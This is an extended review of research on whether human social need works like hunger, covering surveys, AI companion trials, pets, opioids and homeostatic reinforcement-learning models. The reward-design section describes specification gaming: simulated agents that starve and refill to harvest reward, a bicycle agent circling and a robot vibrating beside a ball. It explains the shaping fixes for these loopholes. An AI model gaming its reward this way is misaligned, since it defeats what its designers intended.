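Kushlev and colleagues considered two explanations for why additional company stops helping. People's need for company may already be met, or their social lives may be taking time from work, hobbies and other things that make life good.

To test the first explanation, they sent 168 American students short surveys five times a day for a week. The surveys asked whether they had just been socialising, how close they felt to others and how good they felt. Students who socialised more were in a better mood, up to about a quarter of occasions, with little gain beyond that. Feelings of closeness while socialising followed a similar curve, bending at 39 per cent.

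The levelling off in closeness statistically accounted for much of the levelling off in mood. Among students who socialised little, more socialising went with feeling closer to others, which in turn went with a better mood. This indirect effect was about a third as strong in students who socialised an average amount and undetectable in those who socialised most. This pattern is the best evidence in these studies that more company stops helping because the need for connection has been met.

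Tiredness could also explain these survey answers, because someone worn out by a week of socialising may feel less close to the people they are with. The study compared different students, so it cannot show that any one student's need was met as the week went on. In a second group of 174 students, mood did not level off in the same way, although there was a weaker indirect effect for general positive feelings.

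Among students in the second group who spent a lot of time socialising, feeling close to others mattered less to how positive they generally felt (P = 0.046). The result for life satisfaction was similar but not statistically significant (P = 0.057). Kushlev and colleagues take this to mean that there is a limit to how much a satisfying social life can add to happiness, and that a very sociable person would gain more by attending to something else. Both results are close to the significance threshold and the sample was small, so the idea needs a larger test.

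Neither paper measured tiredness directly. In Ren and colleagues' hourly reports, people who had dealt with several kinds of people felt no worse than those who had dealt with one, which gives some reason to doubt that tiredness explains the flattening. However, an hour may be too short for tiredness to show. An experiment could separate all three reasons by giving people plenty of company, letting them rest, freeing their evening of obligations, and then offering them a relaxed visit from a friend. People who still declined would probably have had enough company.

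### The number of close relationships

Hours of company may be the wrong thing to measure, since Baumeister and Leary described a need for lasting bonds. Someone could therefore be satisfied with their relationships while spending most of the week alone.

Kushlev and colleagues found a hint of this among the students they studied. The happiest seemed to be those who socialised relatively little but felt close to others, and the least happy those who socialised a great deal without feeling close to anyone. Hall describes similar research in which people with a strong need to belong had more relationships, both close and casual, but were not necessarily with other people more often.

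If the brain regulates the number of close bonds, people should replace those they lose and let others lapse when they gain new ones. Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2014), in *Persistence of social signatures in human communication*, followed the phone calls of 24 British students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. The people they called changed considerably, but each student's characteristic split of calls between the person they called most, the next person and so on stayed much the same. As new friends came in, old ones dropped out or received fewer calls.

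Saramäki and colleagues think this stability probably reflects limits on time and on the emotional effort that close relationships require, although it looks like regulation. A student who calls a new friend every evening has less time to call an old one. If so, the number of close friends stays steady because people have other demands on their time and effort, much as a person's spending stays steady when their income does.

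Limited time is a better explanation for new friends displacing old ones than for people replacing friends they have lost. A student whose best friend drifts away gains several free hours a week and could spend them on anything. If the student uses them to build another friendship, that suggests the student misses something that friendship provides. The pretend families in women's prisons suggest the same. Replacing lost friends is therefore better evidence of a need than a stable number of friends is, although it is as consistent with a minimum number of bonds as with a set point.

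### Approval

In *Characterizing the mechanisms of social connection*, a review of brain and behavioural research, Delgado, Fareri and Chang (2023) argue that approval matters to people because it signals that a relationship is secure. In their view, a parent's smile or a word of praise makes people feel safe and accepted, and so helps to meet a homeostatic need to belong. If they are right, approval should matter less to someone who already feels accepted.

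Several laboratory results fit that prediction. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which people felt better when a group included them than when it left them out, but being included more than anyone else did not make them feel better still. In another experiment, being accepted by more members of a group made people less aggressive, but each additional acceptance had a smaller effect. Hall cites work in which exclusion strengthened the need to belong and inclusion temporarily weakened it, much as satiation would.

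Brain evidence does not settle this question. Delgado and colleagues report that approval and money activate overlapping parts of the striatum, which suggests that people value approval as a reward. But money is a poor example of a reward that people stop wanting, and the overlap would occur whether approval served a need with a set point or was a reward in its own right.

Social media lets researchers study people who can receive almost any amount of approval. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. They tested a model from research on how quickly animals work for rewards. The model weighs the effort of posting against the likes a person misses by waiting. People miss more likes by waiting when likes come in faster, so the model predicts that they will post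 again sooner.

People behaved broadly as the model predicts, posting more often when their average rate of likes was higher. This might be because popular people have more to say, so the team also ran an online experiment that controlled the rate of likes. Participants again posted more often when likes were more frequent. The model explains this without assuming a point at which people have enough likes.

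If the desire for approval worked like hunger, people would seek less of it once they had received plenty. A rat that gets a large pellet for each press of a lever fills up sooner and then stops pressing. But before it is full, it may well press faster for large pellets than for small ones, and most people on social media may never receive enough likes to feel they have had their fill. The results are therefore evidence against satiation at ordinary levels of approval, but weaker evidence about very high levels. Ren and colleagues leave open whether the benefit of likes levels off as the benefit of company does.

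The two sets of findings may also differ because the experiments on inclusion mostly measured how people felt, while the research on likes measured what they did to get more. People might keep posting to get more approval even if it adds little to their happiness. To test whether getting more likes reduces the desire for them, an experimenter could give some users far more likes than usual for a week, return them to their normal rate, and see whether they post less than before.

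### Status

Status is the respect and deference that a person receives compared with others. It differs from acceptance, because a group can like a member without looking up to them. If the desire for status worked like hunger, people who had it would want it less.

In five studies with more than 6,000 participants, Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020, *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*) found that people with higher status in their groups wanted high status more than people with lower status did. People also wanted status more when the researchers had randomly assigned them to a high-status position, so the pattern can't be due only to ambitious people rising to high status.

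People with high status seemed to have a stronger desire for it partly because they were more confident that they could gain or keep it. People with little prospect of status apparently want it less, or at least say they do, whereas a hungry person still wants to eat even with no prospect of a meal. Some may play down their desire for status because they don't expect to get it, in which case the studies understate how much people at the bottom would like to rise.

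People can also want high status without wanting more of it. A senior manager who rates status as very important may mainly want to keep her position, just as a well-fed person still wants to be well fed. Status is easy to lose because it depends on how others are doing, so someone who wanted only a fixed rank would have to keep working as rivals improved. Constant striving for status therefore does not prove that the desire has no limit. But if status worked like hunger, gaining it should weaken the desire for it, and in these experiments it did not.

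A defender of the homeostatic view can reply that people seek status as a means of belonging, and that the need to belong could have a set point even though the pursuit of status appears to have none. High rank attracts company and makes exclusion less likely. On this reading, someone who keeps pursuing promotions or followers may lack close relationships, and admiration from people they hardly know does little to replace them. They keep seeking status for the same reason that someone keeps eating food that contains too little of what they need.

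Some people may plausibly seek approval and status because they lack close relationships, which fits Delgado and colleagues' view that signs of approval serve the need to belong. As a general explanation, this fits poorly with experiments in which people who were randomly given a position with status then wanted status more. The assignment should not have made them lonelier, and greater confidence is a simpler explanation. Researchers could test the homeostatic explanation by checking whether people care less about status after gaining a close friend or partner, even if their rank and free time stay the same. Until someone shows this, the comparison with hunger is reasonable for company and close relationships, doubtful for approval and poor for status.

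## Can calls, chatbots, pets or drugs satisfy the need for company?

Teenagers who spend a few hours alone feel less lonely if they can message their friends, and a fifteen-minute chat with a chatbot can ease loneliness about as much as a text chat with a stranger. Neither result shows that the substitute meets the need for company, because anything that dulled the feeling of loneliness would have the same effect. Opioid drugs, for example, seem to reduce the distress of separation in isolated animals without providing company. Two chatbot trials, lasting three and four weeks, found little or no reduction in loneliness.

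### Meeting a need and silencing its signal

A meal, a large glass of water or an appetite suppressant can each reduce hunger for a while, but only the meal supplies energy. Substitutes for company may differ in the same way. A call to a sister may do much of what a visit would. Other substitutes might resemble company closely enough for the brain to respond as though it were present, as when a soft tunnel reduces activity in the isolation neurons of a lone mouse. A drug might relieve the distress without resembling company at all.

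Since social contact has no unit of measurement, researchers have to judge a substitute by its effects:

| Measurement | If the substitute meets the need | If it only silences the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during use | Falls | Falls |
| Loneliness after use stops | Builds up again gradually | Soon returns to the level expected without the substitute |
| Interest in real company after use stops | Lower than after the same time alone | As high as after the same time alone, or higher |
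| Other effects of isolation, such as fatigue and alertness to threats | Shrink | Mostly continue |

Most studies of people have measured loneliness only during or just after use, when both columns predict a fall. The other measurements are more informative but not decisive. For example, a calming drug might make people less alert to threats even if they still needed company.

### Online contact

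The adolescents in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* spent two sessions alone, on different days and in varying order. In one session they had no contact with anyone. In the other they kept their phones and laptops, and reported spending about 47 per cent of the time in touch with other people. Nearly all used instant messaging, but only three of the 40 made voice calls and two made video calls.

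Loneliness rose in both sessions, but less when participants had their devices and could message friends. Over three hours, it rose by 0.63 standard deviations with devices and 1.04 without. Boredom also rose less with devices, but good mood fell by the same amount in both sessions.

Online contact also affected the adolescents' later behaviour. When a task offered a high reward in a social setting, they decided faster after total isolation than after isolation with devices. Those whose loneliness differed most between the two sessions also tended to differ most in speed (r = −0.45), and no such link appeared in the non-social setting. This is better evidence than a loneliness rating because it suggests that messaging reduced how eagerly they pursued social rewards.

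Online contact made less difference to their alertness to threats. In *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* (Towner, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), the same 40 people learned that one coloured shape sometimes came with an unpleasant metallic screech and another never did. After isolation, with or without online contact, they found the threatening shape more unpleasant and more worrying than at baseline, and the two sessions did not differ significantly. Online contact had eased their loneliness without detectably reducing this other effect of isolation. This is what one would expect if it had partly suppressed the feeling without meeting the need for company.

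The devices may have had two opposing effects on threat learning that cancelled out. They reduced loneliness, which went with stronger threat learning, and boredom, which went with weaker threat learning. Only after total isolation did participants still find the shape more unpleasant than at baseline once the screech had stopped. This hints at some benefit from online contact, although comparing the sessions directly showed none.

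The experiment cannot show whether messaging satisfies a craving for company, because isolation did not produce one. The adolescents' wish for social activity did not rise during either session, and Towner and colleagues report that it was lower after both than at baseline. The researchers had predicted an increase, which isolation did produce in adults in Massachusetts and Vienna, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In Vienna, four half-hour calls slowed the increase without stopping it.

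If online contact counts for less than meeting in person, the social homeostasis model predicts that it will only partly satisfy the need for company. Allsop, Tye and Krystal propose in *Social Homeostasis* (2025) that social media can increase the quantity of contact while people value its quality less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone needs 3 units of contact a day, and that an hour with a friend provides 1 unit but an hour of messaging provides only 0.2. They would need three hours with friends or fifteen hours of messaging. If they gave up two hours with friends for four hours of messaging, they would spend twice as long in contact but get 0.8 units instead of 2.

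This would explain how someone could be in touch with people all day and still feel lonely. It remains a proposal, because nobody has measured how much an hour of messaging satisfies the brain's need for social contact.

### Pets and touch

If touch matters as much to people as it seems to matter to mice, a dog should count as company. Kotrschal (2026) argues in *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health* that animals can satisfy human needs for touch, emotional connection and purpose. Stroking an animal can lower heart rate and blood pressure and raise oxytocin. But oxytocin also rises in some animals during separation, so a rise alone doesn't show that someone's need for company has been met.

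Soft touch may matter to primates. Allsop and colleagues mention the psychologist Harry Harlow's work from the 1950s, in which young monkeys became attached to soft, lifeless objects. But this attachment doesn't show that the monkeys needed less company. To test whether soft touch reduces the need for company in people, researchers would have to isolate volunteers, give some of them gentle touch from a machine or a fabric, and see whether those volunteers then sought less contact with other people.

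The evidence that pets reduce loneliness is poor. Kotrschal, who is sympathetic to keeping animals, acknowledges that reviews have found no clear protection against loneliness. He also acknowledges that studies following owners over time have found no benefit on a range of mental health measures. Much of the research is also weak. When his team searched for studies of dogs in special education, they could use only 18 of 822 articles.

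Kotrschal counters that averages can hide benefits to particular people. He describes a school class in which children responded very differently to a dog's presence. His argument is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to predict who will benefit. Surveys could also miss a real benefit if lonely people are more likely to get a pet.

Dogs complicate the question further because they help their owners meet people. Someone who feels less lonely after getting a dog may owe this to talking with neighbours on walks rather than to the dog's own company. Indoor cats would provide a better test of whether a pet's company can itself reduce loneliness.

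### AI companions over minutes and weeks

AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people recruited online spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. The final groups were small, with 54 people chatting with an AI companion, 46 with another participant and 32 with a chatbot they believed was a person, while 37 watched YouTube and 58 did nothing. Each person answered three questions about loneliness before and after.

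The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as the human partner did. Watching YouTube had no significant effect, and loneliness rose from 41 to 46 points among people who did nothing. However, the human partner was a stranger from the same recruitment site, and the two communicated only by text, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the chatbot would match an evening with a friend.

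Chatbots may relieve loneliness more when people believe they are talking to a human. In the condition that involved deception, people who believed the chatbot was human averaged 26 afterwards on a 100-point scale combining loneliness and lack of connection, compared with 34 for those who knew it was an AI. But only 37 per cent of the deception group believed it, and the researchers excluded the rest, so the remaining 32 people may simply have had more convincing conversations. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

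In a week-long study, the companion also reduced loneliness consistently, so the effect was not just first-day novelty. But it may have relieved loneliness each day without satisfying the need for company, as a daily painkiller can relieve pain without treating its cause. One test would be whether people were still less lonely on the eighth day, without the companion.

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

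By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes, as Fang and colleagues note. The random assignment can only show differences between kinds of chatbot use. After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to either of the two voice versions ended up a little less lonely than those assigned to text, and people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose freely. None of these differences exceeded 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

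*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that included the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a large and lasting one. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

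### Why heavy users can be lonelier

In the four-week trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is compatible with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured after 15 minutes, although the two findings seem to conflict.

Suppose Leo's loneliness score is 60 out of 100 most evenings. He talks to a chatbot for an hour and his score falls to 50, but by the next evening it is 60 again. Nadia's score is usually 30, and she rarely opens the app. An experiment would show that the chatbot helps Leo every time, while a survey would show that heavy users are lonelier than light users. Both findings would be correct, even though the chatbot had not made anyone lonelier.

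Lonely people seem to seek out AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5 per cent of app-store reviews of Replika, a popular companion, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 per cent of reviews of ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which addresses the simplest form of reverse causation but not cases where someone becomes lonelier during the study, such as after a breakup in the second week, and then talks to the chatbot more. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, such changes could account for the whole association between use and loneliness.

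Chatbots could also make people lonelier by replacing human contact. If an hour with the app eases Leo's loneliness, he may turn down an invitation he would otherwise have accepted, and after some months have fewer friends to invite him. Under the homeostatic model, any effective substitute should make people seek less company, just as a snack makes them want dinner less. Spending less time with people is therefore not evidence of harm by itself, because people would also see less of others if a substitute met their need, but they would feel no worse.

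The longest study's results are consistent with chatbots harmfully replacing human company, but cannot establish that they do. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured general well-being, not loneliness. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who used them more heavily at the second survey had lower well-being then, even after adjusting for their earlier well-being.

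Time spent with people in person statistically accounted for much of this link. Heavier users saw less of other people, and those who saw less of others felt worse. The indirect association was small, at about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so the order of events is uncertain. A user whose closest friend moved away during the year would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk to the chatbot more.

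Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to no use, light use or heavy use for several months, then taking the chatbot away for a week. If it had met their need for company, heavy users should at first be no lonelier than people who had spent that time with friends. If it had only suppressed the feeling of loneliness, that feeling should return within days, and they should be keen to accept invitations. If it had replaced their friends, they would receive fewer invitations.

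### Opioids

Opioids include morphine, heroin and similar substances that the brain makes. In the late 1970s, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and others proposed that friendly contact releases the brain's own opioids, which soothe and feel pleasant. In their view, when an animal is alone, less is released and the animal feels something like drug withdrawal. An opioid drug acts on the same receptors, so it could relieve the distress of isolation while the animal remains alone.

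Much of the animal evidence fits. According to *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis*, opioid drugs usually make distressed, isolated animals seek contact less, and drugs that block opioid receptors make them seek it more. Blocking the receptors can also stop a reunion from soothing the animal. This last finding matters most because it suggests that company itself relieves distress partly through the body's own opioids.

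Opioids tend to promote play and social exploration in animals that are not short of company, so the drugs do not simply sedate them. The same drug can increase or reduce sociability depending on the animal's state. The review suggests that opioids make rewards more attractive and threats less alarming. Morphine may therefore make play more appealing to a contented rat, but relieve an isolated rat of the distress that would have driven it back to its companions.

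In people, the effects are smaller and less consistent. Blocking opioid receptors makes people feel slightly less connected, and it weakens but does not remove the connection they feel when looking at pictures of those close to them. Opioid drugs slightly reduced anxiety before public speaking, but in four studies they did not make healthy people feel better in response to stressful tasks. Most of these experiments tested people who were not short of company, whereas the hypothesis predicts the strongest relief in people who are. Nobody has yet tested whether the comfort people get from support or reunion depends on opioids.

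Evidence from drug users suggests that some people take opioids to relieve loneliness. Patients prescribed the opioid methadone have said that they also took illicit opioids to relieve the pain of loneliness, and among people with chronic pain, loneliness predicted daily opioid use. Overdose deaths rose in Norway and the United States after the lockdowns of 2020 but not in Sweden, which had no lockdown. Changes in treatment and in the drug supply could have contributed to the rise.

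If the hypothesis is right, opioids are the clearest example of a substitute that silences the signal without meeting the need. People who take them feel less need for company, make less effort to find it and may end up more isolated, especially since others often shun people with an addiction. A direct test would be to isolate animals for several days, give some a single small dose of an opioid, let it wear off, and then reunite them all with their cagemates. If the drug only silenced the signal, treated animals should seek as much contact as untreated ones, and if it met the need, they should seek less. Repeated doses would confound the test by causing withdrawal, and that distress could itself make the animals seek comfort.

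## How is a reward with a set point written, and how does one without it behave?

Neuroscientists who study hunger and thirst have written an equation for a reward with a set point. An action's reward is how much closer it brings an agent to its set point, so the reward shrinks as the agent gets what it needs and turns negative when the agent gets too much. An agent that earns a fixed reward for every social contact has no reason to stop at any level.

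### Drive and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from rewards. It can explain how a rat learns to press a lever for food, but it takes the value of the food as given. Theories of homeostasis explain why food is worth more to a hungry rat, but not how the rat learns where to get it. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011). In their theory, now known as homeostatic reinforcement learning, the animal still learns from reward, but the size of the reward depends on the animal's needs.

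The theory first reduces all the animal's needs to one number, the drive:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |hₖ* − hₖ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one regulated quantity, such as blood sugar, h₁* is its set point, and k is the number of such quantities. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference regardless of sign, so a surplus counts as much as a shortage. The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance and how the needs combine. The reward r for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

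r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose company is an agent's only need, with a set point of 10 and a current level of 4 in invented units, and each contact adds 2. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so it starts at 36. The table compares this regulated reward with three others a designer might choose.

| Contact | Level | Drive | Regulated | Constant | Capped | Diminishing |
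|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to 6 | 36 to 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Second | 6 to 8 | 16 to 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Third | 8 to 10 | 4 to 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 10 to 12 | 0 to 4 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |

The total diminishing reward after c contacts is the natural logarithm of 1 + c. Only the relative sizes of the rewards within each column matter, because multiplying them all by ten would not change which actions bring the most reward.

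### When each agent stops

With the constant reward, an agent that always does whatever brings the most reward keeps making contact for as long as each contact reduces its other rewards by less than 1. A trained AI system may or may not act this way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a related problem, in which bonuses collected at every step of a task can favour longer episodes or putting off the end.

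The diminishing reward never reaches zero. The thousandth contact still adds about 0.001, and the total has no ceiling. An agent with this reward stops only if contact has some drawback, such as effort. If the effort of each contact subtracts 0.1, the agent stops after nine contacts. If it subtracts only 0.01, the agent stops after 99. The regulated agent stops after three contacts in both cases, and would do so even if contact took no effort, because the fourth would move it away from its set point.

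An agent with the capped reward also stops after three contacts if contact carries any penalty. Unlike the regulated reward, the capped reward is no larger for contact after a long absence than after a short one, so it would fail the deprivation test. It also gives an agent with too much company no reason to leave. At level 12, the regulated agent gains 4 by withdrawing until its level is back at 10, while the capped agent gains nothing. Baumeister and Leary's minimum number of relationships resembles a cap, whereas the social homeostasis model requires the regulated form.

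With a regulated reward, one need can also reduce the value of meeting another. Suppose the agent is hungry too, with a food level 6 units below its set point. Its total drive is then about 51, and the first contact lowers it to about 39, so the contact is worth about 11.5 instead of 20. If the food shortage is 10 units, the same contact is worth only 5. This agrees with the finding that hunger can override the need for company in isolated mice. The effect depends on the constants, however. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin's fuller statement of the theory, requires n to be larger than m and m to be larger than 1. If m were 1, the needs would add up and hunger would not affect the value of company.

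With the same constants, the agent avoids risk. At level 4, one certain contact is worth 20. A coin toss between two contacts and none brings the same amount of company on average, but its average worth is only 16.

The agent doesn't have to know its set point in advance, because it can learn from the rewards which way to move. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units away from the set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over 1,500 steps, their average level approached the set point, and no agent strayed more than 61 units from it.

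### Decay and the return to company

So far the level has changed only when the agent made contact, so a regulated agent would reach 10 and never seek company again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, identified this as a shortcoming of the original theory. They made the agent's internal state change continuously, even when the agent does nothing, the way a body uses up food.

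Suppose the agent's level of company falls by 1 an hour. Just after reaching the set point of 10, the agent would lose 4 by making another contact. An hour later its level is 9, and a contact would take it to 11, which is just as far from the set point, so the contact would earn nothing. After two hours its level is 8 and a contact earns 4, so the agent makes contact every two hours. An agent that plans ahead would also make contact every two hours, but it would do so at 9 and let the surplus run down, which keeps it within 1 unit of the set point.

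The agent seeks contact more often when its level falls faster or when each contact adds less. If each contact added only 1 unit, the agent would need one every hour. So even when the set point works perfectly, more time in contact can be a sign of poorer contact, as may be the case with messaging.

The diminishing reward in the table would not recover in this way, because it depends on how many contacts the agent has ever had. After a thousand contacts, the next would be worth 0.001 even if the agent had since spent a year alone. The agent's interest would return only if a designer tied the reward to a level that falls over time.

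### Starving and refilling

A designer might reward the agent for refilling its level but ignore the decay, perhaps because a contact is easier to record than a gradual loss. The agent then has a reason to let its level fall so that it can be rewarded for refilling it.

An agent that tops up from 8 to 10 every two hours earns 4 each time, or 12 in six hours. If it instead stays alone for six hours, its level falls from 10 to 4. Three contacts in quick succession then earn it 20, 12 and 4, a total of 36, which is three times the reward for the same number of contacts. Ten hours alone followed by five contacts would earn 100, compared with 20 for topping up every two hours. The agent therefore earns more per hour if it stays alone longer before making contact.

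Penalizing the decay removes the incentive. As the level falls from 10 to 4, the drive rises from 0 to 36, so the hourly penalties are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. They add up to 36, which cancels the reward for returning to 10. The total is also zero for any other path that ends at the level where it began. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) states that the rewards over any period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that starts at level 4 can therefore never collect more than 36 in total, however long it runs, whereas a constant reward has no such limit.

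Robots and simulated agents have found loopholes of this kind. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent that earned reward for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting reward on each approach without reaching the goal. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Like the agent that starves and refills, the bicycle-riding agent could keep collecting reward because it was not penalised for moving away from the goal.

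In an animal, the unpleasantness of isolation could serve as the penalty for decay away from the set point. If reunions were pleasant and isolation neutral, an animal could gain by leaving its group just to come back. The isolation and reunion neurons of the Harvard mice seem to provide both a penalty and a reward, but nobody has tested whether the two balance, as the equation requires.

### Discounting

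So far, a reward has counted the same no matter when it comes. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 20 is worth 18 if it comes one step later and 16.2 if it comes two steps later.

Without discounting, the regulated reward gives an agent no incentive to make contact sooner. Starting from 4, the agent earns 36 whether it makes its three contacts now or next week. Keramati and Gutkin point out that such an agent would value a path that threatened its survival as highly as a safe one. With γ at 0.9, three immediate contacts are worth 34.0, and the same contacts after a two-step wait are worth 27.6.

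The reason becomes clear when we add up the discounted rewards. Each step's closing drive is also the next step's opening drive, so most terms partly cancel. If the agent ends at its set point, what remains is:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the starting drive, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The sum in brackets measures how far the agent is from its set point and for how long, with later deviations counting less. Since the agent can't change D₀, it maximises its reward by keeping that sum as small as possible. If γ is 1, the second term is zero, and the agent gains nothing by reaching the set point sooner.

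Discounting also makes starving and then refilling a net loss. If an agent falls from 10 to 4 in three steps and refills in three more, it loses 36 in reward and then regains 36. The losses come first, so they are discounted less, and with γ at 0.9 the total discounted reward for the cycle is about −6.2.

Engineers use a similar tool, potential-based shaping, to prevent reward cycles. It adds rewards that guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it rules out profitable cycles by restricting the added reward to a discounted difference between one state and the next. Applied to drive, that reward would be D(before) − γD(after). The regulated reward equals this shaping reward minus (1 − γ)D(after), which is a tenth of the remaining drive when γ is 0.9.

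That small penalty makes the agent regulate itself. Shaping alone would block the starve-and-refill cycle but leave the agent indifferent to how much company it had. A designer who did not want to rely on discounting could penalise the agent for its current drive at every step, which would discourage delay directly.

### Anticipation

A regulated agent may seek company when it has no shortage. Suppose it is at its set point of 10 and can predict three hours alone, in which it will lose 2 units an hour. If it does nothing, its level falls to 4 and its total reward is −36. If it first makes one extra contact, its level rises to 12 and it loses 4 in reward. It regains that 4 as its level returns to 10, then loses 16 as its level falls to 6, so its total reward is −16, which is 20 higher than if it had done nothing.

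Keramati and Gutkin used the same reasoning to explain how animals become tolerant to alcohol. In the experiment they modelled, a signal came before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, and when the signal came without ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because doing so kept its temperature closer to the set point over the whole day.

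Someone who sees friends every evening before a long trip may therefore be regulating their social contact even if they are not lonely. This makes studies of daily life harder to interpret, since researchers would need to know how much company people expect to have as well as how much they have had.

### Bonuses and misleading signals

An agent can have a set point and still go past it. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus, T, that their simulated agent received for eating very tasty food, whether or not it was hungry. The agent then ate more and settled above its original set point.

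With the squared drive, a bonus of T per contact raises the effective set point by T divided by twice the amount each contact adds. Suppose each contact in the example also brings a bonus of 8. The fourth contact then gives a reward of 4 instead of −4, the fifth gives −4, and the agent stops at 12. If each contact added only half a unit with the same bonus, the agent would stop at about 18. If contact added nothing, every contact would give a reward of 8 without limit, as with the constant reward.

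This could explain how people have a limited need for company but an apparently unlimited wish for approval. If a like on social media gives a bonus of pleasure but does little to meet the need for company, people could keep seeking likes even with a normal set point for company. Nobody has measured the size of that bonus or how much a like meets the need, so this is only a possibility.

A misleading signal can cause a different failure. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate from taste how much a food or drink will help, because digestion is too slow to teach them which action to repeat. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Yet how soon the animals were satisfied depended on the total amount of water they received by either route. What made them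 repeat an action was therefore separate from what satisfied them.

In the model, an agent can keep seeking a substitute indefinitely if it has the right sensory cues, even if it doesn't meet the need. If an agent at level 4 expects 2 units from a contact and receives none, it still credits itself with a reward of 20, and its level stays at 4. The next contact will look just as rewarding unless the agent learns to correct its estimate. This is how Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. A companion that offered the cues of friendship without meeting the need for contact could have the same effect.

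### Simulated agents with social needs

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gave simulated animals a need for company alongside a need for energy. The set points were 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for what he calls socialness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step an agent compared the two urges:

urge = (set point − current level) × (1 + visible opportunity)

If both levels are 0.5 and neither food nor company is in sight, the urge for company is 0.3 and the urge to eat is 0.2. If food with an opportunity value of 1 comes into view, the urge to eat doubles to 0.4 and the agent eats.

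Khan compared three versions of a group of six agents living in a world where the food supply was constant, changed gradually or changed abruptly. The first version had fixed set points. In the second, a signal modelled on cortisol lowered the energy set point when conditions worsened. This is a form of allostasis, which means keeping stable by adjusting the set points. The third added a signal modelled on oxytocin, which rose when agents groomed each other and made them harder to stress.

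Over 24 runs in each condition, the agents with a movable energy set point lived about 13 per cent longer than those with fixed set points. The agents with both signals lived about 29 per cent longer, and the advantage grew as the food supply became less predictable. They also stayed closer to their set points than the fixed agents, partly because a set point that moves towards the current level reduces the distance by itself.

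In the simulation, company could help agents survive a food shortage if it also buffered stress. The simulation did not test the claim that long isolation lowers the social set point, because the set point for socialness stayed at 0.8 throughout. An agent with more company than its set point did something else. Agents became aggressive or avoided higher-ranking neighbours when they were stressed, not when they had too much company. This is closer to the defensive explanation of long isolation than to the homeostatic one. The agents chose actions by a fixed rule and did not learn from reward.

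Yoshida and Man (2025) used reward learning in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In their simplest experiment, one agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner who had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and a high level had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at every step. A run ended early if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

When the agent's drive depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared. Letting it see its partner's energy made little difference. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

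D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

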